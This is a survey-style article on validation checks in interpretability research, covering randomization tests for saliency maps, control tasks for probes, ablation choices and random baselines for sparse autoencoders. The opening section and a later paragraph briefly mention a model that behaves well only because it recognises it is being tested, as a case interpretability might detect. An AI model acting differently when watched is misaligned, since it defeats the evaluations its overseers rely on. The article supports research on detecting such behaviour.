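# Validation checks in interpretability research: what they test, how widely they are used and what they miss

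## What interpretability methods claim and how the claims failed

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks. Developers choose how a network is trained, but what it learns is stored in millions or billions of numerical weights that are set by training and that nobody can simply read. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models do and what people know about how they do it. Closing this gap would have practical uses. For example, a model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested, and examining its internal computation might reveal this when its answers do not.

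Of the many published explanations of this kind, several prominent ones later turned out to be wrong or weaker than they looked. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review co-written by researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, admits that "conflating hypotheses with conclusions has regrettably been commonplace". The field responded with validation checks, which test whether an interpretability result reflects the model or only looks plausible.

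### The methods and their claims

Most of the methods work on activations, the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input. When a language model processes the word "bank", each layer computes a long list of numbers for it, and the list depends on whether the sentence is about money or rivers.

A saliency map is a picture meant to show which parts of an input mattered to a model's output. For a photograph that a classifier labels "dog", the map might highlight the pixels around the muzzle. Many saliency methods trace gradients back from the output to the input to estimate how much a small change in each pixel would change the output. Barez and colleagues point out that a map of influential pixels does not show how the model represents those pixels or uses them from layer to layer.

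A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. A researcher might save the activations for each word in a few thousand sentences and train a probe to tell nouns from verbs. High accuracy supports the claim that the activations contain information about the property, but it does not establish that the model uses that information, since a layer can contain information that no later computation uses.

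Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) make a more ambitious claim, that they can find the model's concepts without anyone naming them first. An SAE is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. If h stands for the list of activations, the SAE looks for

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

where the directions d are the same for every input, n is usually several times the length of h, and almost all the coefficients z are zero for any one input. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent. If one latent is active mainly where a text mentions borzois, researchers may label it a borzoi detector. Often a language model writes the label, and an auto-interpretability score then measures how well that description predicts when the latent is active. The standard training objective rewards a small reconstruction error and a small total of active coefficients.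 Nothing in it rewards a latent for matching a concept that the model itself uses.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular task. A well-known example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. Given the text A B C A B, it predicts C using two attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in a text. The first head marks each position with the token before it, and the second uses those marks to find what followed the earlier B.

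Researchers test such a claim by ablation, which means replacing an activation with another value (zero, an average, or one from another input) to remove its information. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of inserting activations from the prompt "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is". If the answer moves from "Paris" towards "Rome", the replaced activations carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. The experiment can't detect information that the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

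Steering changes a model's output by editing its activations. To steer refusal, researchers average the activations on prompts the model refuses, subtract the average on prompts it answers, and add a multiple of the difference while the model runs. This difference is a direction in activation space, and adding it makes refusals more likely while removing it makes them less likely. These results are evidence that the direction influences refusal, but they do not show that researchers have found the mechanism behind refusal, because other directions and components may also matter.

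### Why validation is hard

Researchers can't check an explanation of a trained model against a correct answer, as they can with an image classifier's labels, because nobody knows the correct explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's own reasoning. Most later work relies on this distinction. In practice, researchers measure faithfulness by how closely a circuit or explanation reproduces what the full model does. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judges can rate only plausibility, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation.

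Their invented example shows that an explanation can help users without being accurate about the model. Suppose a system highlights random content words whenever the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users will learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible, and their decisions will improve, even though every highlight misrepresents what the model relied on.

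*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that the published human explanations some evaluations treat as ground truth can be subjective or incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe how this happened even with small networks, trained on group operations (a kind of abstract arithmetic). Three teams carefully reverse-engineered such networks. The first proposed an account of the learned algorithm in 2023, the second argued in 2024 that this account was incomplete and offered a different one, and the third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete.

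Measurements can also go wrong without warning. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) documents six ways in which common measurements of language models return a believable number when they should return an error. In one of them, the estimate of a single attention head's contribution is up to three times too large on certain architectures. The evidence comes from one research programme and four models, so it is a poor guide to how common the faults are.

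So researchers fall back on indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the tests' results on faithfulness can vary by task and by model. One indirect test asks whether an explanation helps to predict what the model would do if the input were different. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this test in *Would this change your answer?*. In one of their cases, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the experimenters renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared once in 30 attempts. This is solid evidence that the parameter names caused the error, and obtaining it required no access to the model's internals.

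They then gave an AI agent three tools that read activations: an SAE and two kinds of language model trained to describe activations in words. None helped the agent predict the effects of such edits better than it could from the transcript alone. The tools' outputs looked informative because they usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they almost never connected the two. One tool's outputs included an explicit causal statement for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour. The test covers only causes that editing the prompt can reveal, so the tools may still do better on other questions, but those are harder to check. For example, Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic has used interpretability tools to look for signs that a model recognises a test without saying so, a question with no known answer.

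### Five kinds of failure

The failures behind today's checks fall into five kinds.

Some methods give much the same output regardless of what the model has learned. When the model's weights are random, a saliency map can still outline the object in a photograph, and an SAE can still produce latents with sensible descriptions. Researchers can test for this by repeating the analysis on a randomized model, which has the same architecture but random values in place of some or all of its weights.

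A probe with enough capacity can learn the task from its training examples, in which case its accuracy reflects what the probe learned rather than what the activations encode. Researchers test for this with a control task, which has random labels that a probe can get right only by memorizing them.

A circuit's faithfulness score can depend on the kind of ablation used to measure it. The same circuit may look faithful under one kind and unfaithful under another. Repeating the test with several kinds shows how much of the score is due to the circuit rather than the choice of ablation.

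A method can improve on a proxy metric, a convenient measure that stands in for usefulness or truth, without becoming more useful. Barez and colleagues report that SAEs with better reconstruction for a given number of active latents do not reliably perform better on practical tasks. Two benchmarks address this problem. SAEBench scores SAEs on such tasks, and AxBench compares interpretability methods with prompting and other simple alternatives.

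Finally, many studies had no known correct answer to check explanations against, so a plausible but wrong explanation could be accepted. Researchers can plant a known answer, for instance by deliberately training a model to have a particular behaviour (a "model organism"). *Pando* (2026) uses a decision tree, a fixed sequence of simple questions that leads to each output, as the planted answer.

A further difficulty underlying these five is that large networks often contain several pathways that are each sufficient to produce the same behaviour. Two teams can therefore find incompatible circuits that both pass an ablation test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this as the field's deeper problem. A comparison with random weights cannot decide between the circuits, because both may beat the random network.

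### Null baselines

A null baseline is a version of an experiment in which the claimed structure is absent by construction, so a good score there is a warning that the method can score well without that structure. For example, if a paper strip meant to turn red in water containing lead also turns red in distilled water, a red strip from the kitchen tap is no evidence of lead. Randomized models and control tasks apply the same idea, since random weights have learned nothing and random labels follow no rule.

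*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 null baseline in neuroscience, in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The paper runs a similar small test on BERT, an early language model, with randomly set weights. Its analysis of 300 film-review sentences found parts of the activations that correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted the label with some success.

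The salmon result came from testing thousands of locations without correcting for the number of tests, and the same correction would remove the correlations in the random BERT. The harder cases are results that are well above chance but no better than the same method gets on a random network. Different words still produce different activations in a random network, and a probe can exploit those differences. Chance is therefore the wrong baseline for such methods, and a paper that reports only "better than chance" doesn't show whether the method detected anything the network learned.

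Researchers also have to choose which null to use. They can randomize the whole network, though the paper calls beating that null "a low bar". They can also randomize a single block, rotate the activations at random, or use a copy of the model from partway through training. Each null removes something different, so a finding can beat one and fail against another.

### Three degrees of adoption

The weakest way for a paper to use a validation check is to cite it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), for example, argues that explanations need testable content, and cites in support the finding that a method explains nothing about a model if its output survives randomizing the model's weights. This is a legitimate use of an earlier result, but it does not test any new method.

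In the intermediate case, a paper reports a validation check in an appendix but words its main claim as it would have without the check. In the strongest case, the claim would have had to be withdrawn or narrowed if the check had come out badly. A reader can usually tell these cases apart by imagining the opposite result and asking whether the abstract would have to change.

Recent guidance encourages researchers to make their claims depend on the results of validation tests. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which includes a reporting checklist for methods that score input features, recommends reporting at least one randomization test, which could be done in an appendix. It also says that a method largely insensitive to the model's parameters should not by itself support strong claims about the model's reasoning. *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability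 research, asks whether a paper's claims are falsifiable and presents randomization tests as a good example of an experiment that could have refuted its hypothesis. It acknowledges that perhaps no single paper meets every item on its list.

The test of activation-reading tools by Karvonen and colleagues is an example of the strongest degree. All four researchers had helped develop one of the three tools, and three of them had worked on a second. They tried other predictor models and had an AI system optimise the prompts and settings overnight. They still found no benefit, and they reported the negative result in the abstract.

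## Testing saliency maps on models with randomized weights

Researchers often judged saliency maps by eye, for example by checking whether a map traced the bird in a photograph that a classifier had labelled "bird". *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that some popular methods trace the bird almost regardless of what the network has learned. In one example, the researchers used a method called guided backpropagation to make a map for a network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. They then replaced all of the network's weights with random values, which erased what it had learned, and made the map again. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable.

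They explain the mistake by comparing such maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no trained model, but it outlines a bird in a photograph because brightness changes at the bird's outline. Its output looked strikingly similar to some saliency maps. A viewer who already knows the answer is "bird" can easily mistake such an outline for the network's reason.

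### The two tests

The parameter randomization test measures how similar two saliency maps of the same image are, one from the trained model and one from a model with randomized weights. If the trained model's map depends on its learned weights, the two maps should differ.

Adebayo and colleagues ran this test in two ways. In cascading randomization, they randomized the layers one after another, starting with the layer nearest the output, until the whole network was random. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, an image classifier. In the other version, they randomized a single layer at a time and kept all the others as trained, which shows how much the map depends on each layer. The two versions gave similar results.

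The label randomization test checks whether a saliency map depends on the relationship between images and labels. The researcher shuffles the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 may be labeled 7, and trains a second network on the shuffled data. Adebayo and colleagues trained this network to more than 95 per cent accuracy on the training images. A network can reach that accuracy only by memorizing the shuffled labels, and it does no better than guessing on new images. The researchers then compared its maps with those from the network trained on the correct labels, using the same images. If a method produces the same maps for both networks, the maps cannot explain how an image relates to its label, such as how a CT scan relates to its diagnosis.

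Both tests need a measure of similarity. Adebayo and colleagues used four:

- Spearman rank correlation, which compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship).
- The same correlation after removing the signs, so that a pixel counts equally whether it raises or lowers the class score.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the two maps patch by patch.
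- The correlation between the maps' histograms of gradients, which summarize the direction of edges.

As a calibration, they compared real maps with random noise, and all four measures averaged close to zero.

| Method | How it makes a map | With random weights | With random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures how much a small change in each pixel changes the class score | Map changes | Map changes |
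| Grad-CAM | Combines the last convolutional layer's outputs, weighted by their influence on the class score | Map changes | Map changes |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value | Signs change, outline stays | Signs change, outline stays |
| Integrated gradients | Averages gradients between a blank image and the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the images | Signs change, outline stays | Signs change, outline stays |
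| Guided backpropagation | Computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back | Almost no change | Some change, but the map still highlights most of the object |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass the test, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. For gradient × input and integrated gradients, the result depends on the similarity measure. The signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers, but the unsigned correlation and SSIM stayed high, and the bird remained visible in the maps.

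### Why maps survive random weights

One reason a saliency map can look similar after the weights are randomized is that some methods multiply the gradient by the input. For example, a linear model might have inputs of 10 and 0.1 and trained weights of 1 and 2. Gradient × input then gives 10 and 0.2. With random weights of 0.5 and −3, it gives 5 and −0.3, so the first input ranks first both times.

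The gradient of a linear model is its weights, and in this example randomizing them reverses the order of the two inputs. The second input has the higher value under the trained weights (2 against 1) and the lower value under the random ones (−3 against 0.5). Multiplying by the input hides this reversal because the first input is 100 times as large as the second, so the second can have the larger product only if its weight is more than 100 times as large. After the multiplication, only the minus sign on 0.3 reflects the reversal, and a map that shows only magnitudes omits it.

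Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect on the MNIST handwritten digits. Both had helped invent integrated gradients, and they were responding to an earlier version of the weight test that ignored signs. Nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, and integrated gradients with a black starting image scores every black pixel zero whatever the weights. These shared zeros push the correlation close to 1 when signs are ignored, but it fell to zero when Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs.

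When they ignored signs but left out the black pixels, the correlation levelled off at about 0.4. They then multiplied images by random numbers, without a network, and found that two such products of the same image had a correlation of 0.42. A correlation of 0.4 can therefore occur even when the map retains nothing from the trained model. They did not claim that this made integrated gradients trustworthy, and they agreed that people look at the pictures rather than the numbers.

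Network architecture can also produce outlines in a saliency map. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides a single 3 × 3 filter across the image and sums the filter's positive responses. The gradient at a pixel depends on which of the nine filter positions covering it respond positively. That pattern of responses stays the same across an even patch of sky but changes at an edge, and the gradient changes with it. The map therefore traces edges even if the filter is random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only tentatively that the same happens in deep networks.

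*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) gives a mathematical reason for a wider group of failures. It covers methods that pass a relevance score back from the output to the pixels using their own rules instead of the ordinary gradient. Of the methods tested, only DeepLIFT produced maps that depended on the network's later layers.

Several of these methods pass back only positive scores, which amounts to multiplying by a matrix with no negative entries at each layer. The product of many such matrices approaches a matrix C whose columns all point in the same direction:

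C ≈ cγᵀ, so Cv ≈ (γᵀv)c

Here v is the list of scores arriving from the later layers, c is a fixed pattern and γᵀv is a single number. The result is always a multiple of c, whatever v is, and scaling the map for display removes the multiplier. In one example, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph were almost identical. DeepLIFT avoids the problem by letting positive and negative scores mix. When Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing, DeepLIFT failed too.

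*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) accepts that these maps barely change when the weights are randomized, but proposes that they represent the input information the network used rather than a score for each pixel. Even if this is right, a map that looks the same for a trained and a random network cannot show a user what training changed.

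### Disputes about the test

A saliency method can appear to fail this test because of the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains only a digit. A correct map should highlight the digit, and a random network's map may highlight it too, so the similarity between the two maps is not evidence against the method. They built tasks in which a correct map would differ from an outline of everything visible. In one task, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Maps from the trained network highlighted the espresso, while maps from the random network highlighted both photographs.

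This was true of guided backpropagation as well as the gradient, so both passed. The evidence consists of example maps and does not overturn the result on X-rays, but it does show that a method can fail the test on one task and pass it on another. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak for choosing between methods.

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) compared integrated gradients with and without the final multiplication by the input. On images, removing the multiplication nearly halved the SSIM, a measure of image similarity, between maps from the trained and randomized models. On text, both versions changed greatly when BERT's weights were randomized. The researchers attribute this to summing many numbers for each word, which lets positive and negative values cancel.

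They conclude that maps are more sensitive to randomization for text than for images. However, they used SSIM for the images and cosine similarity for the text. When they used signed rank correlation for both, the typical score was close to zero in both cases. Some of the difference between images and text may therefore come from the use of different measures.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticize the randomization test more generally. They compared it with occlusion, which blurs the regions that a map ranks highest and measures how far the class score drops. Guided backpropagation does badly under randomization, but it clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients under occlusion. They acknowledge that occlusion is imperfect, because blurred images are unlike those the network trained on. But the gap was large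 enough to need explaining, and they found two causes.

Cascading randomization leaves the lower layers intact until late in the process. If those layers don't respond to part of an image, such as the surface of a lake, no layer above them can respond to it, whether its weights are trained or random. A faithful map should leave the lake blank in both cases. Many networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of ResNet-34, which has skip connections, its class scores stayed strongly correlated with the originals, so the explanation barely changed.

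The other cause is noise. SSIM includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where σ_AB is the covariance of two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C₂ is a small constant. If two maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the score. Pure noise therefore gets an almost perfect result, and methods with noisy maps, such as the gradient, gain an advantage over cleaner ones. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to decide whether randomization affects a map at all. They advise against ranking the methods that pass by how much their maps change.

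Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two revised versions of the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). One of them, Smooth MPRT, averages each map over about 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing. This reduced the advantage of noisy methods only slightly. On the network VGG-16, the largest gap in SSIM between methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34.

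Efficient MPRT randomizes the whole network at once and does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It measures the complexity ξ of each map, using the entropy of its values, and reports the relative increase:

(ξ(random) − ξ(trained)) / ξ(trained)

A positive score means the map became more disordered when the model did. This version ranks guided backpropagation above the gradient methods, the reverse of the 2018 result. Hedström and colleagues also checked how reliable the tests are by measuring whether scores stay stable under small disturbances and change under large ones. Each new version beat the original in 12 of 16 settings, often by a small margin. Neither new version is good enough to settle which method is best, and in some settings a map of random numbers ranked above established methods. Every method they tested changed to some degree under randomization, so all pass the yes-or-no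 version of the test.

These disputes limit what a failure shows, but a failure is still informative. If a map stays the same after the whole network is randomized, on a task where the correct map should change, it cannot explain what the network learned. A pass proves much less, because a map can be sensitive to the weights in a meaningless way. For example, random noise generated with the model's weights as the seed would pass easily. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also warns that a method can pass both tests and still be uninformative for practical tasks.

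### Recent use

Researchers still use the weight test in 2025 and 2026, but they vary considerably in how they run it. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists versions that randomize the whole network, single layers, or successive layers from either end. Quantus, an open-source toolkit, includes both revised tests from Hedström and colleagues.

Some papers use the test to limit their own claims. *FedXCrop* (2026), on detecting crop disease, tested SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image. After the classifier and the last feature block were randomized, the map still had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the original. The paper counts this as a partial failure, attributes much of the map to low-level image structure, and warns readers to interpret SmoothGrad's good scores for locating lesions with this in mind. But the correlation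 fell to 0.26 when the whole network was randomized. It should have stayed high if the image alone determined most of the map, so the trained lower layers probably account for much of the similarity in the first test, as Binder and colleagues would predict.

*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that the maps from one of its new methods, SplitLRP, hardly changed when the researchers randomized the last three layers of VGG-16, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. The maps from two of its other methods changed more than those from every rival, and the paper presents this as evidence of "exceptionally strong dependence on the learned weights". It cites the criticism by Binder and colleagues, but they advised against ranking methods in this way.

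The result still depends on the similarity measure. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that the same maps were more similar by Pearson correlation than by rank correlation. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of criticism by Binder and colleagues. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) ran the test because its maps can look like the output of an edge detector. It randomized every weight and compared maps for 100 images using three measures. The Pearson correlation was 0.28, and the regions the maps selected overlapped by only 4 per cent, which is good evidence against the edge-detector explanation.

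A random network may also stop responding to its input, which makes its map blank or uniform. This happened in *Playing the network backward* with LIME and KernelSHAP, two methods that hide parts of an image and record the effect on the output. The paper gives uniform maps a similarity of zero, the best possible score. The same problem arose with one of the driving models in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026), which treated the correlation as undefined. In *GeoXplain* (2026), a tool for explaining weather models, the maps' strength fell almost to zero once the whole network was random. Such a collapse shows that the map depends on the weights, but only because a model that doesn't respond to its input has no effects to map. The *GeoXplain* paper says that passing the test does not establish scientific validity.

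For the steering model in the driving study, the rank correlation was still 0.56 after every weight was randomized. The paper attributes the remaining correlation to the geometry of the input, which is plausible because Sundararajan and Taly obtained 0.42 with no network. The 0.56 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar the maps of two random networks would be.

*GNN-VIEW* (2026) makes that comparison by applying integrated gradients to a trained weather model and to five copies with different random weights. The maps from the random copies resembled one another because the copies shared an input and an architecture. The trained model's map always resembled them less than they resembled each other, both for a forecast of Hurricane Laura and for 100 other predictions. This is stronger evidence than a low correlation alone because it separates the effect of training from the similarity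 that any two networks would show on the same input.

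## Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can give convincing results on a model with random weights, as can the saliency maps that Adebayo and colleagues tested. This is a problem if researchers interpret the SAE's latents as concepts that the model learned.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) showed this by randomizing the language model (transformers are the type of network behind most language models). *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained model and randomized parts of the sparse autoencoder instead.

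### How text alone can produce convincing latents

An SAE's encoder turns a list of activations h into the latents' coefficients z, and its decoder uses these to build a reconstruction ĥ. In the standard version, training adjusts both parts to minimize the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the coefficients z, weighted by the constant λ. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active. Some newer versions limit the number of active latents directly. For example, a TopK SAE keeps the k largest coefficients for each input and sets the rest to zero.

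This objective depends only on the activations, so it rewards capturing a pattern that comes straight from the text as much as one that the model computed. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token enters the network as a fixed list of numbers called its embedding. Random weights scramble these numbers in the same way every time, so the activations for "small" resemble one another wherever the word appears, and an SAE can reduce its error by giving "small" its own latent. Heap and colleagues found such a latent at layer 12 of a randomized model. The language model used to write the descriptions described it as responding to adjectives of size.

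They also give a short calculation. Suppose the activations are a sparse sum of directions plus some noise, h = Dz + ε, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a matrix of random weights W gives

Wh = (WD)z + Wε

The random layer W changes the directions from D to WD but leaves the sparse coefficients z the same, so an SAE can search for the same pattern after the layer as before it.

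Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, which may add sparse structure of their own. Heap and colleagues passed sparse data and Gaussian noise through a small random network. SAEs could represent the sparse data much more sparsely than the noise before the inputs passed through the network, but only slightly more sparsely afterwards. The researchers leave open whether random transformers mostly preserve structure from the text or mostly create it.

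Separate evidence suggests that some of the interpretable structure in activations comes from the text. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches for readable concepts in the raw dimensions of a model's activations, without an SAE. The search scored between 0.60 and 0.68 on random copies of three language models and between 0.76 and 0.84 on the trained models, where 0.5 is chance. The paper attributes the random models' scores to similarities between token embeddings that persist through the random layers.

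### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap and colleagues used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers also released the weights from before training. They trained SAEs on models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each:

- The trained model.
- A copy with random numbers in place of all the weights. Each matrix kept the mean and variance of the trained one.
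- A copy randomized in the same way, except that the token embeddings and the output matrix kept their trained values.
- The model at "step 0", with the random weights it had before training began.
- A control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word looked different every time it appeared.

The control removes the link between a word and its activations, so descriptions of its latents should predict nothing.

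For each SAE, the researchers sampled 100 latents and had Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, describe them. They scored the descriptions with a test called fuzzing, in which the language model sees texts with certain tokens marked and judges, from the description alone, whether the marked tokens activated the latent. The randomized models' scores were close to the trained model's and far from the control's.

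The reconstruction scores followed broadly the same pattern. On some of them, the two copies with matched mean and variance resembled the trained model more closely than the step-0 model did. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because training changes the overall size of the weights, and the matched copies keep the size the weights have after training. One common measure, how much a model's predictions worsen when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations, doesn't apply here because a random model predicts text badly either way.

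The result held when they trained some of the SAEs on ten times as much text and varied the dictionary size. They also trained tiny SAEs on Pythia-1B, with dictionaries only twice as long as the activations and four latents active at a time. These were clearly worse at reconstruction, but their auto-interpretability scores were similar to those of the full-sized SAEs, so the scores are a poor guide to an SAE's quality.

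The trained and random models did differ in the kinds of latents they produced. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation spreads over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t. A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of log 8. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as it should if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the randomized models it stayed low.

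The difference between the trained and randomized models is clearer in individual latents than in averages over 100 latents. In the randomized versions of Pythia-6.9B, the more tokens a latent activated on, the less accurately its description predicted its activity. In the trained model, some latents activated on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. These latents are the best candidates for concepts that the model learned.

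In the examples from random models, most latents respond to a single word. One latent responded to "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and the name of a lighting company, Stark Raving Solutions. Its description was about people or entities with authority over something. Another responded to "Christian" in both "Christian leaders" and "Hans Christian Andersen", and its description mentioned religion. A reader who saw only the descriptions could think both latents represented abstract concepts.

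### How the conclusion changed

The first version of the paper, from January 2025, said in its introduction that SAEs "provide limited insights into the computational structure learned by the underlying model". The version published at the ICLR conference in 2026, retitled *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, draws a conclusion about the metrics instead. It says that a high average auto-interpretability score does not guarantee that an SAE has found features the model learned. It also says that SAEs may capture information from trained models that random models lack.

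The narrower claim fits the evidence better. The first version already reported the difference in entropy, which suggests that SAEs find something different in trained models.

Other researchers had made similar points soon after the first version appeared, in a thread on the forum LessWrong about how seriously to take the finding. One commenter argued that single-token latents are the easiest to describe, because "activates on this token" is a simple rule for a language model to apply. The same commenter had found a latent that tracked a token's position in the text and argued that an SAE would not find such a latent in a random transformer. Another commenter blamed the evaluation method and predicted that latents from random networks would prove much worse on inspection.

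The thread also quotes a control from Anthropic's first SAE paper, published in 2023. The researchers trained an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights and found many single-token latents, for words such as "file" and "nature". Other latents responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts such as computer code, and the researchers could not find sensible interpretations for them. They concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would.

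Anthropic's researchers reached this view by reading the latents of one small model themselves. When a dictionary has tens of thousands of latents, researchers rely on an automatic score instead, and Heap and colleagues showed that this score did not distinguish trained models from random ones, even on much larger models. The replies explain why the score is high on random models, but they also confirm that the score alone can't support a claim about learned concepts.

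### Testing SAEs with known features

Korznikov and colleagues first tested whether SAEs recover the true features when these are known. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features, and made artificial activations by adding about 20 of them at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 latents, of which about 20 could be active at a time, so their settings matched the data. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was above 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

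The experiment compared feature recovery with explained variance, which measures reconstruction on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. When all features were equally common, two types of SAE, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, reached an explained variance of 0.67 but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. In a more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, explained variance was 0.71 and the two types recovered 297 and 225 features, almost all of them among the most common.

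The February 2026 abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* said that SAEs recover only 9 per cent of the true features and so "fail at their core task". But the later abstract, listed by the ICML conference, says that three of four types recovered 7 to 9 per cent. The fourth, TopK, did considerably better. It was also the best of the four on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark whose artificial features are correlated. Korznikov and colleagues think its advantage comes from the simplified data, because TopK did not stand out in their tests on real language models.

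Recovery also depends on how crowded the space is. Heap and colleagues ran a similar test with 512 features in 256 dimensions and about five active at a time. With the right sparsity setting and enough latents, their SAEs recovered the features almost perfectly. Nobody knows how crowded a real language model's activations are, so the 9 per cent recovery rate in the earlier test is not an estimate for real models. But the earlier test shows that an SAE can reconstruct its data fairly well while missing more than nine-tenths of the features that generated it.

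### Randomizing the SAE

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines by fixing part of the SAE at random values, or keeping it close to them, and training the rest. In a frozen decoder, the latents' directions stay fixed at random values, but the encoder learns when to use them. In a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can change during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In a frozen encoder, random weights largely determine which inputs activate each latent, and the SAE learns only the activation threshold and the directions.

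They trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3-8B, then compared them on three tests besides reconstruction:

- Interpretability is the accuracy with which a language model, given a description of a latent, predicts which of 100 passages activate it. Half of the passages do.
- Sparse probing selects the latent that best separates two groups of texts, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures how accurately a probe can classify the texts from that latent alone.
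- Causal editing changes one fact about a subject, such as the country that Paris is in, by replacing latent values. The score averages success at changing that fact with success at leaving others alone, such as the language that Parisians speak.

The headline result is that the random baselines nearly matched the trained SAEs. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. These figures do not all come from the same baseline, as the scores for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B show:

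| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder came close to the trained SAE on sparse probing but did much worse on causal editing. The soft-frozen decoder matched the trained SAE on causal editing but not on sparse probing, and it averaged 0.88 on interpretability. The frozen encoder was much less interpretable, with only about 30 per cent of its latents scoring above 0.7.

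Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the trained SAEs' advantages were statistically significant, using three training runs per version. The advantage was significant in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Training the whole SAE therefore usually improves the scores, but often by less than one would expect if they measured how well an SAE finds real features.

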